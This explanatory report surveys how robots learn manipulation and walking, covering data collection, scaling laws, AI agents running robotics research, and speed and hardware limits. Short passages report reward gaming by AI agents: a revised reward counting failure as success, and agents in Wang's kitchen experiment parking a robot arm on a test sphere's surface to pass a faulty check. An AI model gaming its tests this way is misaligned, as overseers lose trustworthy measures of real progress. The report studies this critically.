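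Generalist gives people a pair of pincers to wear while they do ordinary jobs. *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) calls them "data hands" and says they capture both images and very small movements. The wearer can feel the object and work at full speed, and there is no robot to buy or repair. But a robot's arm may not be able to follow the path the wearer's arm took. Pincers also don't record how separate fingers work together or how legs move.

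Video of people is the most plentiful source of robot training data. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people cooking or folding laundry, but he thinks recovering precise finger movements from two-dimensional images won't be possible for the foreseeable future. Figure pays people to make videos for training. By the time it announced Index, it had paid $15 million for 16 million uploads, a little under a dollar each. It planned to spend more than $1 billion on data and computing over the following year, so it evidently doesn't expect better chatbots to make the data unnecessary.

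The evidence conflicts on how much a robot can learn from watching people. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that human video helped a VLA only after it had trained on enough different scenes, tasks and types of robot. Human video then nearly doubled performance in situations that only the human data covered. Physical Intelligence attributes this to how the network represents human hands and robot grippers. The two representations were unrelated without varied robot training, and overlapped more as the robot data became more diverse. If human video always requires varied robot training first, it can supplement robot data but not replace it. Generalist and Figure have since pretrained models on recordings of people alone and found large benefits. They may not have needed that training because they used far more human data, and because the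 pincers in Generalist's recordings already resemble a robot's gripper.

Simulation costs almost nothing per hour, and may get cheaper still if AI agents can build the simulated scenes, but it is weak at modelling contact. When a gripper closes on an object, the outcome depends on tiny deformations and on friction that varies across the surface, and an error of less than a millimetre can make the robot drop a glass of water. Goldberg reports that policies trained in simulation often fail on real objects for this reason. The small Qwen model that Pikus and colleagues trained in simulation is an exception, but the exact grip seldom mattered much in its tabletop tasks.

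Robots can also practise on real objects by trial and error, which can make a policy better than the people whose demonstrations it learned from. Generalist says that learning from experience helped its robots work faster than their demonstrators. But this practice happens in real time and wears out machinery, and a person or an automated system has to put the objects back and judge whether each attempt succeeded.

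Goldberg proposes collecting data from robots already in commercial use. Because general-purpose robots do not yet exist, companies would start with a single task involving varied objects, such as sorting parcels, and use conventional engineering to make a robot reliable enough to sell. The data it gathers would then help it learn related tasks, as Ambi's robots moved from sorting parcels to stacking them. Goldberg has a stake in this approach through Ambi. It is a sensible way to pay for data, but a robot would not learn to handle laundry from data on 100 million parcels.

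### Walking learned in simulation

Walking robots largely avoid the data shortage. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a controller called S0 that keeps a humanoid balanced while it walks, crouches and reaches. Engineers converted more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement into movements of the robot's joints, then trained the controller to reproduce them in a physics simulator. In this kind of reinforcement learning, a controller receives more reward the closer it stays to the recorded movement, and a fall ends the reward. Over many attempts, it learns which forces keep the body upright.

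Figure ran more than 200,000 copies of the simulation in parallel. If each ran in real time, one hour would provide 23 years of practice. The engineers also varied properties such as friction and weight from copy to copy, a technique called domain randomisation, so that the real robot would be just one more variation for the controller to handle. The finished network has 10 million parameters. It takes in joint positions and body motion, and sends out commands a thousand times a second.

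Simulation works better for walking than for handling objects because less has to be modeled accurately. A company knows the weight and shape of its own robot precisely, the feet touch the ground in only a few places, and each step can correct a small error in the last one. A robot's hand, by contrast, has to deal with objects that nobody has measured.

Language models contributed almost nothing to S0, which receives no words or pictures. A better general model might choose where the robot should go, but it would not change the robot's balance. The general models in Berman and colleagues' tests likewise relied on a pretrained walking policy to move a four-legged robot. At least one essential part of a generalist robot has therefore advanced separately from general AI, although it uses the same kinds of chips and neural networks.

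### What larger datasets have achieved

Companies that collect robot data hope for a scaling law, a formula that predicts how much a model will improve as its training data grow. Developers of language models have used such formulas to decide how much to spend. Generalist reported one for GEN-0, a model it had trained on 270,000 hours of recordings by November 2025. The company pretrained copies of the model on different amounts of data, trained each copy further on 16 sets of tasks, and measured how badly it predicted the next action in recordings it had not seen. For a pretraining dataset of $D$ recorded movements, the error was

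$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $D_c$ and $\alpha$ are constants that the researchers fit for each set of tasks. Each doubling of the data multiplies the error by $2^{-\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, for example, a doubling would cut the error by about 7%, and halving the error would take 1,024 times as much data. So the law promises steady progress, but at a price that keeps rising.

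The formula predicts imitation error, not success rates. The error is averaged over every moment of a task, but a robot can fail at a single moment, such as when it pushes a button through its hole. The formula also implies that the error would fall to zero with unlimited data, which can't be right, because no two people fold a shirt the same way. In blind tests on real robots, Generalist found that more pretraining raised the success rate, but it has no formula for how fast the rate rises. Models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving as the data grew, while those with 6 or 7 billion kept improving.

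Figure published a similar law on 17 September 2026 along with its new model, Helix 2.5. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), Figure trained four models on increasing portions of Index, with the largest portion eight times the size of the smallest. It used the smaller runs to predict the error of the largest before training it. The prediction was off by 0.54% of the total improvement between the smallest and largest runs. The forecast is impressive but covers only three doublings of data and one model size.

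Both companies also compared policies pretrained on recordings of people with policies that lacked this pretraining but had the same training on the task. PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026) reports Figure's results, from 140 attempts at each task with each policy.

| Model and task | Success without pretraining | Success with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Helix 2.5, folding four towels | 9% | 62% |
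| Helix 2.5, tidying 13 to 15 toys | 5% | 40% |
| Helix 2.5, making a bed | 11% | 67% |
| GEN-0, servicing a robot vacuum | 2% | 50% |
| GEN-0, folding a box | 13% | 81% |
| GEN-0, packing a phone | 42% | 62% |

GEN-1, which Generalist released in April 2026, succeeded 99% of the time at each of the three GEN-0 tasks and folded a box in 12 seconds, compared with about 34 for GEN-0. It had trained on over half a million hours of recordings from wearable devices and needed only about an hour of robot data per task. Its success rates are the best for a policy of this kind, but Generalist chose the three tasks and says that other tasks it tried did not reach 99%. The rise from GEN-0's 64% average also does not measure the effect of data alone, because GEN-1 had new algorithms and more practice by trial and error.

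Figure's test was harder in a different way because it took place in 30 rented San Francisco Bay Area homes where the company had collected no data, and used toys, towels and bedding that were new to the policies. Helix 2.5 completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, while the same network without pretraining completed 35, or 8% (Figure reports 9%). Figure had trained a separate version for each of the three chores on data from other places, so only the homes and objects were new. Infobae adds that no test task made up more than 1.9% of Index. At the rate Index was growing, however, 1.9% of a single day's uploads could be more than 900 hours, so the model may have been trained on many hours of bed-making.

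极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) quotes the robotics entrepreneur Nikolai Ensslen, who argued that the failures prove that a robot trained by imitation cannot generalise. He counts a system as generalising only if it works in a new place every time. That definition confuses unreliability with failure to generalise, since a robot that drops one towel in five at home will drop towels elsewhere too. A fairer test is whether the robot does worse in an unfamiliar home than in a familiar one. In Figure's one relevant comparison, Helix 2.5 did at least as well at one of the chores in unfamiliar homes as an earlier policy that had twice as much task data and was tested in the same place where that data was collected. This suggests that Helix 2.5 fails mainly because the chores are hard for it anywhere. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* (2026) notes that Figure does not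 regard general-purpose humanoids as a solved problem.

GEN-1.5, from August 2026, is less reliable than GEN-1 but learns new tasks much faster. Generalist showed it one demonstration of each task, lasting between 3 and 12 seconds, and it then succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. The demonstration went into the model's 30-second memory, and its weights did not change. After ten small training updates on five minutes of demonstrations, the average rose to 83%. The tasks were short and simple. Even so, learning from one demonstration makes the shortage of data for each job much less serious, provided somebody has already paid for the pretraining.

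Physical Intelligence's π0.7 learns from data that other developers might discard, including clumsy demonstrations and failed attempts by earlier policies. A policy that imitated all of this indiscriminately would learn to be mediocre, so Ai and colleagues labelled each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. When the robot works, they prompt the policy with the labels for a fast recording of quality 5 with no mistakes, and it produces movements to match. The policy could fold a T-shirt using a type of robot for which the training data contained no laundry, about as well as expert operators did on their first try at controlling the same robot to fold one. With a person coaching it in words, it also loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer.

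### Whether robots still need a general model to start from

Pete Florence, Generalist's chief executive, told Understanding Robots that roboticists had worried for a couple of years that all the generalisation was coming from "the language model-y stuff", with only a thin layer of robotics on top. He thinks GEN-1.5 is "washing away" that concern. His best evidence is how the model used a dustpan without instructions. It had learned to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush, but when given a dustpan instead, it scooped the block up and tipped it in. Generalist searched nearly 1.9 million scenes of training data and found nothing similar. In an essay on world models, Generalist (2026) says that about 99% of GEN-1's parameters started from scratch, and calls vision-language training a "crutch" for a time when robot data were scarce.

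At least some of these systems still start from general models. π0.7's backbone is Gemma 3, a Google VLM with 4 billion parameters, and a second general model, originally built to generate and edit images, produces pictures of what the robot should achieve next. Understanding Robots also describes Generalist's approach as a combination of language-model training and physical data. The remaining 1% of GEN-1 could matter more than its size suggests if it includes a pretrained image encoder, since Chen and colleagues' small policy did much worse without one. Improvisation does not prove physical learning either. GEN-1.5 also removed a sheet of paper covering a bowl before putting a block inside, but the day after the announcement, the evaluation company Robocurve found that Anthropic's Opus 5 could do the same by controlling a robot directly, although it took seven minutes instead of seven seconds.

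Helix 2.5 is better evidence for Florence's view than his own company's models are. In 2025, Figure's *Helix* argued for turning the knowledge in VLMs into robot actions, and Helix 02 still started from a VLM. For Helix 2.5, Figure began with random weights and pretrained on Index alone, and the policy succeeded in more than half of its attempts in homes it had never entered. A robot evidently doesn't need a VLM to cope with unfamiliar rooms and towels if it has enough recordings of people. But Figure's test didn't require the robot to understand unfamiliar requests, because each version of the policy knew only one chore. RT-2 got its ability to follow new instructions from the web, and π0.7 still relies on a VLM for that ability.

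Generalist could measure how much each source contributes by training its model on increasing shares of its recordings, with and without a VLM as the starting point. If Florence is right, the VLM's advantage should shrink as the physical data grow. It would probably shrink towards zero when the robot handles new objects but persist when it follows new instructions. In that case, a company could build a robot for a fixed list of chores without a general model, but not one that does whatever its owner asks.

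### Brain computation and Moravec's paradox

Physical data might also have to make up for something that evolution gave people. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, an essay for Epoch AI, starts from an estimate of how much computing a brain does. A brain has about 100 trillion synapses, each of which fires between 1 and 100 times a second, and Erdil counts each firing as roughly one arithmetic operation. That gives $10^{14}$ to $10^{16}$ operations a second. A 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so learning everything an adult knows takes

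$$10^{9} \times (10^{14} \text{ to } 10^{16}) = 10^{23} \text{ to } 10^{25} \text{ operations}$$

When Erdil wrote, leading AI models already matched or exceeded the brain in computing power and learned from far more data. Since people were still better at some tasks, the brain must have better algorithms for those tasks. Evolution must have provided this advantage through the brain's layout and methods of learning rather than through knowledge stored in the genes, because the genome is hundreds of thousands of times too small to describe the brain's connections. Evolution had the most time and the strongest pressure to improve the brain for seeing and moving, so Erdil expects plumbers and car mechanics to keep their jobs longer than programmers.

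Moravec's own explanation also rests on evolution, but Erdil's allows for a remedy, since a machine with worse algorithms can catch up if it has much more data than a person gets. Machines have caught up this way in language. Goldberg estimates that a large VLM learns from more than 3,000 times as many years of material as a 30-year-old has lived. Robots have had far less data. A 30-year-old has been awake for about 175,000 hours, so GEN-1's half a million hours amount to about three people's experience. If GEN-1 were still clumsy, that would fit Erdil's explanation. Index takes in another 175,000 hours every three or four days. If robots remain clumsy after thousands of lifetimes of such data, then either recordings of other people are a poor substitute for having a body, or robots need a better algorithm.

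Erdil calls the argument speculative, and the estimate for the whole brain doesn't show how much of its computing goes into movement. Walking also fits the argument poorly. Animals have walked for hundreds of millions of years, much longer than they have had hands that could thread a needle, so by that reasoning walking should be among the last skills machines acquire. Yet a network with 10 million parameters learned to walk once a simulator could supply the practice. How long ago a skill evolved seems to matter less than whether a machine can get enough accurate experience of it. For hand skills, that depends on whether simulators improve or recordings of people prove good enough.

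## AI systems that do robotics research

General AI can also improve robots indirectly, by doing the work of roboticists. Much of that work happens at a computer. Roboticists write the software that connects a robot's cameras and motors, decide which behaviour to reward during training, build simulated rooms for robots to practise in, run experiments and work out why some fail. Coding agents, which are general models that write programs, run them and act on the results, now do part of each of these jobs.

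Robotics research by AI systems depends more on programming and running experiments, where general models have advanced fastest, than on the spatial judgement needed to control a robot directly. The finished robot doesn't have to contain a general model. An agent could train a network as small as Figure's 10-million-parameter balance controller, and the robot would run it on board without an internet connection.

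### Eureka and reward design

In reinforcement learning, a policy learns whatever earns the most reward, so somebody has to write a reward that leads to the right behaviour. For a robot hand that should lift a cup, the reward at each moment might be

$$r = -a\,d + b\,h - c\,f$$

where $d$ is the distance between the fingers and the cup, $h$ is the cup's height above the table, $f$ is the force of the grip, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are weights that an engineer chooses. If $c$ is too large, gripping costs more than lifting earns, and the hand learns to rest against the cup without picking it up. Engineers traditionally found such mistakes by training a policy, watching it fail and adjusting the formula.

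In Eureka, a system from 2023, a language model wrote the reward as code, a policy trained on it in simulation, and the language model used statistics from the training run to write a better version. Its successor, DrEureka, also chose training settings that help a policy carry over to a real robot. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, warns that a revised reward may count failure as success. The score then rises although the robot has learned nothing useful, so researchers have to measure the real outcome separately.

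Agents have since taken on whole training projects. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), a coding agent ran training experiments for a simulated four-legged robot on four graphics processors. Its work was more a mixture of research and engineering than a search for the best settings. For example, it dealt with a simulator that had trouble starting up.

### Project Fetch

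In August 2025, Anthropic asked eight of its staff, none of them robotics experts, to make four-legged robots fetch a beach ball (Anthropic, *Project Fetch*, 2025). The organisers randomly split them into two teams of four, one with Claude and one with only the internet. Each team first drove its robot with the manufacturer's controller. It then had to connect its own computers to the robot's camera and lidar (a laser sensor that measures distances), write a control program and use it to bring back the ball. Finally, it had to track the robot's position, detect the ball and make the robot fetch it without human control.

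The team with Claude finished seven of the eight tasks, and the team without Claude finished six. On the tasks that both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot. The other team believed incorrect claims online and gave up on the easiest method until the organisers gave it a hint. But it was quicker at writing a control program and tracking the robot's position. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects.

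This was one experiment with two teams on one day. All the participants used Claude daily, so the team without it may have been slower than people who had never relied on it.

In phase two of *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 worked without a human team. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first prompt, and approved commands and each move to a new task. The model's times are averages of three trials.

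| Tasks timed | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Claude Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four that both teams finished | 361 min | 181 min | 9 min 35 s |
| Those four and detecting the ball | Not finished | 264 min | 12 min 7 s |

The comparison of under 10 minutes with 181 minutes covers connecting to the camera, connecting to the lidar, writing a control program and tracking the robot's position. It leaves out every task in which the robot had to bring back the ball. Opus 4.7 attempted the final task, autonomous fetching, and got the robot behind the ball, in position to knock it back. But like the human team with Claude the year before, it controlled the ball too poorly to succeed. A researcher with more robotics experience did manage to program the robot to fetch the ball autonomously.

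The speed-up of nearly 19 times is also relative to beginners. An experienced roboticist would not have spent hours finding out how to connect to the robot, so the result is better evidence of how easily newcomers can now use robots than of how much faster a robotics laboratory could work. As Ilie and colleagues note, none of the tasks required training a policy to control the legs.

Even so, Project Fetch partly supports the acceleration claim. Opus 4.1, the best Claude model at the time of the first experiment, could not do the tasks alone and got stuck connecting to the robot. Less than a year later, its successor did five of them in 12 minutes. Ilie and colleagues say that Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics, so general progress in AI was apparently enough to automate this part of the work.

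### ENPIRE and experiments on real robots

Most of the work in training a robot policy for a difficult task is a cycle of trying a method, resetting the objects, judging the result and changing the method. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) let coding agents run that cycle on real robots. Eureka could use thousands of simulated attempts a minute, but a real arm makes one attempt at a time.

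People and agents first build what the system calls an environment, a set of programs that lets the robot practise unattended. It has three parts:

- Safety limits restrict where and how the arms may move. If an arm breaks a limit, the attempt counts as a failure and the robot resets. The grippers also limit their own force, so that a bad contact makes the robot stall instead of breaking something.
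- Automatic scoring decides whether each attempt succeeded. People record a few minutes of successes and failures and specify how accurate and fast the scoring must be, and an agent writes a program to tell the two apart. For threading a zip tie, the program checks from two cameras whether the strap passes through the head. For inserting a pin, it combines the camera image with the height of the gripper and the force on it.
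- Automatic resetting puts the objects back. The agent writes this program too, often so that practice starts just before the hardest moment, with the pin already above the hole.

People assess these programs, and the agents refine them until they work. The environment then stays fixed, so an agent cannot raise the success rate by making the test easier.

In the second stage, an agent receives a description of the task and some basic training code. It reads research papers, chooses an idea, edits the code, runs the new policy on the robot and studies the videos and logs. Xiao and colleagues had eight stations, each with a pair of robot arms, a computer and its own agent. The agents shared their code and copied changes that had worked at other stations.

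Xiao and colleagues tested three agents on Push-T, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a marked position without gripping it. In simulation, all three solved the task by writing control rules. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 reached a 95% success rate in about two hours, and Kimi Code with Kimi K2.6 took twice as long. On the real robot, two of the three failed, which the researchers attribute to friction and block movements that vary between attempts. This is good evidence that success in simulation can overstate how well an agent will do on hardware, but it comes from one task and one way of writing policies. For later tasks, the researchers encouraged agents to train neural networks as well.

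One task in NVIDIA's *ENPIRE* project was inserting pins into holes 4 millimetres wide, and AI agents reached a success rate of 100%. The project's web page charts more than 80 ideas that a team of agents tried. Keeping the policy close to human demonstrations while it learned by trial and error helped most, adding 10.8 percentage points. Mixing demonstrations into that practice added 3.8 points, and correcting for errors in the arm's controller added 1.3. These techniques are familiar, so the agents were doing competent engineering more than inventing methods. One version of the chart also shows a rise of 12.5 points labelled "re-evaluate". If that means the agents retested the same policy, chance affected the measured score more than any of their ideas did.

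Across its tasks, ENPIRE reports a success rate of 99%, but it counts an attempt as successful if the robot finishes within eight tries. If the tries were independent and each succeeded with probability $p$, the required value would be

$$1-(1-p)^8 = 0.99 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.44$$

A policy that fails more than half the time on a single try could therefore reach 99% over several tries. The tries are not fully independent, since the policy can respond to its last mistake, and Xiao and colleagues reasonably argue that recovering from mistakes is part of skill. But the 99% figure can't be compared with success rates for a single try, and a robot that takes several tries is slow.

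Using eight robots instead of one made the work only about two and a half times as fast. The time to solve Push-T fell from about five hours to two, and the time to reach near-perfect pin insertion fell from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. With more robots, the agents spent more of their time reading one another's results while their robots stood idle, and token use rose faster than the number of robots.

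### Simulations that agents build

Agents can reduce the time they need on physical robots by doing more of the work in simulation, provided they correct the simulator's errors. In *SimEX*, Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent a photograph of a robot's workspace, a description of the objects, an empty model of the robot station and a library of 3D shapes. The agent built a rough simulation from these, then spent hours inventing tasks in it, finding which ones the robot failed, and improving a library of functions for seeing and moving.

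The agent then got five attempts at each task on the real robot, which took about ten minutes of robot time. After each attempt, it ran the same program in the simulation. If the simulated robot behaved differently from the real one, the agent adjusted the simulator until they matched. It then wrote several possible fixes to the program, tried them all in simulation and chose one for the next real attempt.

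On a real robot, the finished programs succeeded in 26 of 30 attempts at moving plates into a box, folding a towel, and scanning and storing two objects. Programs developed only in simulation succeeded in 2 of 30, so those ten minutes on the robot were essential. Hu and colleagues' own version of ENPIRE succeeded in 3 of 30, but it too had only five attempts to learn from, and ENPIRE is designed to rely on hours of practice.

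SimEX also provides a fairly clean test of whether better general models speed up robotics by this route. When Hu and colleagues replaced GPT-5.5 with GPT-6 Astra and kept the rest of the system the same, success at scanning tasks rose from 67% to 82% in a second simulator, not on real robots. This gain is much smaller than the 25-fold gain from using Astra to control robots directly, largely because GPT-5.5 was already doing well at the scanning tasks.

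A rough simulator was good enough here because the agent needed to learn which strategies work, such as gripping a flat plate by its rim, and didn't need to predict exactly how the towel would crease. Tasks that depend on the exact force between two surfaces may need a more accurate one. Commercial tools are making such simulations easier to build. In June 2026, NVIDIA released software that lets agents create scenes in its Isaac simulator, start training runs and test the resulting policies, though it published no measurements of the time saved.

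### What people still do

In SimEX, a person put the objects back after every real attempt. ENPIRE automated that step, but people still had to choose the task, install the robots and cameras, record examples of success and failure, and check the resetting and scoring programs. They also supplied the training code that the agents edited. Much of this work is done only once per task, which suits a factory that repeats one job for years. But a generalist robot needs thousands of skills, so people would have a lot of preparation to do unless agents learned to do it too.

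A longer experiment shows how much work can remain for people even when agents write all the robot's code. In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, Wang (2026) ran a group of agents for 123 rounds over several weeks in a simulated kitchen. The main task was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge. The agents could rewrite the robot's skills and install other AI models, while people could change only the harness, which here included the tests, the agents' memory and the description of the robot's motors.

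The agents made some discoveries. When the condiments were out of view, they requested a model for choosing where to look, fixed a fault in a planner and gave the robot a working search skill. But the robot never completed the fridge task, because its vision software could find shelves but could not tell which was the top one. The agents tried to work this out with geometric rules, which grew to about 3,000 lines of code without solving the problem.

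The length of the task also concentrated improvement on its early steps. If $p_j$ is the probability that step $j$ succeeds once the robot has reached it, a task with $m$ steps succeeds with probability

$$S = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_m$$

The fridge task had about fifteen steps, so even a robot that succeeded at each step 90% of the time would complete the task only 21% of the time. In practice, the robot usually failed at one of the first steps. The agents therefore received almost no evidence about the later steps, and almost all of their accepted changes were to perception.

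People had to repair the harness, including its tests, about twice for every change that the agents got accepted. One test counted the arm as having reached an object if it was inside an invisible sphere, and the agents learned to park the arm exactly on the sphere's surface. Wang concludes that the agents' intelligence rarely limited the system. This is only partly convincing, because the robot could not call on the general models that wrote its software. Wang thinks that finding the top shelf required a vision-language model. GPT-6 Astra, which all the agents used from round 76, can interpret pictures, so a design that let the robot call on it might have avoided the problem. The experiment also had no control group. Wang's conclusion is more convincing for the faulty tests, because a more intelligent agent would still exploit them, perhaps more effectively.

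Faulty tests matter more in robotics than in software, where an agent can usually repeat an exact test easily and undo a change that fails. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that restoring old software doesn't repair a broken object, and that grippers wear and cameras drift out of alignment between tests. They add that giving robots more data from their own practice often helps only modestly, and that the gains can level off or reverse.

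These limits bear on recursive self-improvement, in which a system gets better at improving itself, so that each round of progress makes the next one easier. Han and colleagues propose a test for it. Let $x_0$ be a robot's starting policy, $\varphi$ a procedure for improving policies, $U_\varphi(x_0)$ the policy that the procedure produces within a fixed budget, and $J$ a policy's score on separate tasks. The gain from the procedure is

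$$G(\varphi) = J(U_\varphi(x_0)) - J(x_0)$$

If a system revises its procedure from $\varphi$ to $\varphi'$, researchers should give both procedures the same starting policy and budget and check whether $G(\varphi')$ is larger than $G(\varphi)$. A robot that only gets better with practice would not pass this test, because its procedure has not changed.

Luo and colleagues found no physical study that had isolated gains from recursion, although several systems had some of the necessary components. One ENPIRE experiment comes close. Its agents learned to insert pins and wrote notes on what had worked, and agents with those notes then achieved a high success rate at seating graphics cards in a motherboard. To measure what the notes contributed, researchers would have to compare these agents with equally capable ones that had no notes.

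### How much faster a project can go

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster. If a share $p$ of the time becomes $s$ times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job speeds up by

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose that 60% of a robotics project's time is thinking and coding, and the other 40% is physical work such as running trials, resetting objects and repairing machines. If AI makes the thinking and coding 20 times as fast, roughly its advantage over the beginners in Project Fetch, the speed-up is

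$$\frac{1}{0.4 + 0.6/20} = \frac{1}{0.43} \approx 2.3$$

If thinking and coding take 60% of a project's time, eliminating that time would make the project only $1/0.4 = 2.5$ times faster. The 60% is illustrative, and real projects vary. But whenever physical work takes a large share of the time, making the AI another ten times faster does very little to speed up the project.

Better simulation and more robots both shorten the physical part of a project. The table shows their effect on a project that would originally take 12 months, assuming that simulation replaces half the physical work and that eight robots do the physical work 2.5 times as fast as one, the largest gain that Xiao and colleagues measured.

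| What changes | Thinking and coding (months) | Physical work (months) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.2 | 4.8 | 1 |
| AI only | 0.36 | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| AI and better simulation | 0.36 | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| AI and eight robots | 0.36 | 1.92 | 5.3 |
| AI, better simulation and eight robots | 0.36 | 0.96 | 9.1 |
| AI and eight robots that divide the work perfectly | 0.36 | 0.6 | 12.5 |

The figures for eight robots are approximate because ENPIRE's gain covers whole research runs, including the agents' thinking. More robots also do not shorten steps that cannot be divided, such as waiting for a new part or developing a better robot hand.

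The share of time that goes to physical work also depends on the method, and physical work sets the limit only when the agents are fast enough to keep the robots busy. SimEX needed about ten minutes of robot time per scanning task, but its agent spent 5.4 hours thinking in each of four parallel searches and another 31 minutes between real attempts. Faster AI could still save a lot of time in a project like that. ENPIRE's robots also stood idle while agents read logs and wrote code.

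A better researcher might also need fewer experiments, whereas Amdahl's law assumes that AI leaves the amount of physical work unchanged. SimEX provides some evidence of such a reduction. In simulated tests, an agent that repaired its programs directly after each of five trials reached a success rate of 58% at scanning tasks, while one that first tried its repairs in its own simulation reached 85% with the same number of trials.

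Such savings are harder to achieve when proving that a robot is reliable. ENPIRE's agents aimed for 50 successes in a row at inserting pins, and a policy with a true success rate of 94% would manage that about one time in twenty. To rule out a failure rate of one in a thousand with the same confidence, a robot would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure. A more intelligent agent can't reduce the number of attempts much, though using more robots can complete them sooner.

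## Limits of speed, reliability and hardware

Teleoperation helps show how much a robot could gain from a better general model. If a person can do a task by operating the robot remotely, the robot lacks only control. If skilled operators keep failing, the problem is something other than control, usually the robot's body. A better model can change how a hand moves, but it cannot make the hand stronger or give it a sense of touch.

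### What people can do through robots

Surgeons already stitch wounds through robots. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Are robotics bottlenecked on hardware or software?* points out that people can also fold sheets, move boxes and get around cluttered rooms by controlling robots remotely. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) reports that Russ Tedrake thinks anyone who blames the hardware is making excuses, because a teleoperated robot is "incredibly capable". Some product launches are also evidence of what robots can do under human control. According to *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can’t multitask*, the start-up 1X presented its humanoid Neo as ready for the home, but a person off to the side was steering it.

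Operators do much worse when a task depends on feel. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson's list of limits. Operators get little information about the forces at the robot's wrist and none from its skin. They can do little more with its fingers than open and close them, and Holson guesses from videos that they place things to within 1 to 3 centimetres. With these limits, an operator can make the robot fold a towel but not find a dropped screw behind a radiator.

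Few companies hire remote workers by the thousand to run teleoperated robots, as they might if the robots were cheap as well as capable. Price alone doesn't explain this. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, looked for prices and found a household robot at under $10 a day, which he warns may never have become a real product, and a rugged industrial one at $5,000 a month. Used for two eight-hour shifts a day, the industrial robot costs about $10 an hour. If an operator costs another $5 an hour and the pair works at a third of the speed of bare hands, an hour's worth of ordinary work costs $45. A free AI operator would reduce that only to $30, unless it also worked faster than the person.

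In *Robot Dexterity*, the plan for a research programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Jenny Read (2024) objects to testing robot hardware with a human operator. The human brain is so adaptable that it can work around bad hardware, so an operator's success shows only that some controller is good enough, and an affordable one may not be. Read fears that engineers will use ever more computing power on problems that a better hand would have made simple.

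### Whether AGI could operate a robot as well as a person

In a comment under Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots*, someone, probably Byrnes, uses the teleoperation test to argue for the sufficiency claim. Byrnes argues elsewhere for judging robot hardware by how teleoperated machines perform. People learn to use an unfamiliar teleoperated robot in hours, not years. The commenter would not call a rapid runaway in AI abilities a true intelligence explosion if the resulting systems couldn't use such robots substantially better than people. By this argument, robotics after a true intelligence explosion would be no harder than teleoperation, and nobody would have to wait for AI systems to invent better robot software.

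The argument is strong for an AI that far exceeds people at everything. It is weaker for AGI in the cognitive sense, because operating a robot also takes quick reactions and a feel for movement, which most cognitive definitions leave out. *Embodiment is indispensable for AGI*, a LessWrong essay, rejects the argument. It says that for the argument to hold, an AI trained on pictures and text, with no robot data, would have to work out how to control any robot's motors on its first attempt, at least as well as a teleoperator.

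The lack of touch sensing weakens the argument less than it might seem to, because the human operator can't feel what the robot touches either. But the operator remembers how things feel from a lifetime of handling them. A model may know from text that a peach is soft, but not how hard a particular gripper squeezes when told to close by a centimetre. A person learns this by squeezing a few peaches and watching them dent, so the argument depends largely on whether a model can learn from practice in the same way.

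In July 2026, general models could do this only over short periods. Berman and colleagues deleted most of the history of each attempt, keeping only the first ten turns and the last six or twelve. Only Claude Opus 4.6 did significantly worse, so the other models had apparently learned little from the middle. In another test, models had to use a map to plan a robot's whole route down an L-shaped corridor. Claude Mythos Preview did well after one practice run, but it failed on a harder course even after twenty. None of the models could use a real four-legged robot's camera to steer it once around an office, though a person with a joystick presumably could. GPT-6 Astra has since followed most route instructions in simulated buildings, and it did better on RoboDojo when it could see its full history, so this weakness may already be shrinking.

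Even if the argument is correct, an AI that matched a teleoperator would still handle objects only as well as the teleoperator does, which is clumsily. Economic forecasts usually assume dexterity closer to that of a worker using their bare hands.

### Reaction time

Berman and colleagues estimate that a legged robot needs a command about every 12 milliseconds to balance in real time. General models answering without extended reasoning produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow.

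A simple model of a falling body shows why this matters. Treat a humanoid as a weight balanced at height $\ell$ above its ankles. If it starts at rest with a small lean $\theta_0$ and does nothing, the lean after $t$ seconds is roughly

$$\theta(t) = \theta_0 \cosh\!\left(t\sqrt{g/\ell}\right)$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. With the weight one metre up, a lean of one degree becomes ten degrees in just under a second. A model that takes 2.5 seconds to reply would be giving instructions to a robot on the floor.

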